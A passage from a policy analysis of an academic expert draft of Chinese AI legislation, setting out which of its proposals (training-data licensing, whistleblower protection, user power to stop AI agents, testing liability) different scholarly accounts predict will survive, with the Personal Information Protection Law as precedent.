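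Several other proposals in the academy's draft would test officials' priorities. The draft would let developers train models on published works without permission, as long as they paid and authors could opt out. It would protect employees who report safety problems from retaliation, with a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. Companies that provide AI agents would have to let users withdraw an agent's authority and stop it.

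The following predictions are inferences from each argument, not forecasts by the writers.

| Account | Proposals most likely to survive | Proposals most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Those that suit party aims and have an agency behind them | Those that no agency wants to administer |
| Centralization | Those that repeat Xi's own themes, such as human control | Any that conflict with his stated wishes |
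| Zhang | Cheaper legal access to training data | Costly liability for inadequate testing |
| Yu | Support for data, computing power and favored companies | Duties that slow the building of infrastructure |
| Wang | Duties that bind companies only | Protection for employees who expose officials or speak to the public |

Scholars' drafts have a precedent in the Personal Information Protection Law. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft of it in 2019 and then took part in the entire legislative process. The 2021 law is somewhat similar to his draft.

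Such a similarity would prove little about AI, since officials in any of these accounts could borrow useful wording from professors. But if a proposal that costs companies money, such as liability for poor safety testing, survived in a weak economy without an accident or public scandal to support it, that would be difficult for Zhang to explain and strong evidence that expert advice can change a law.
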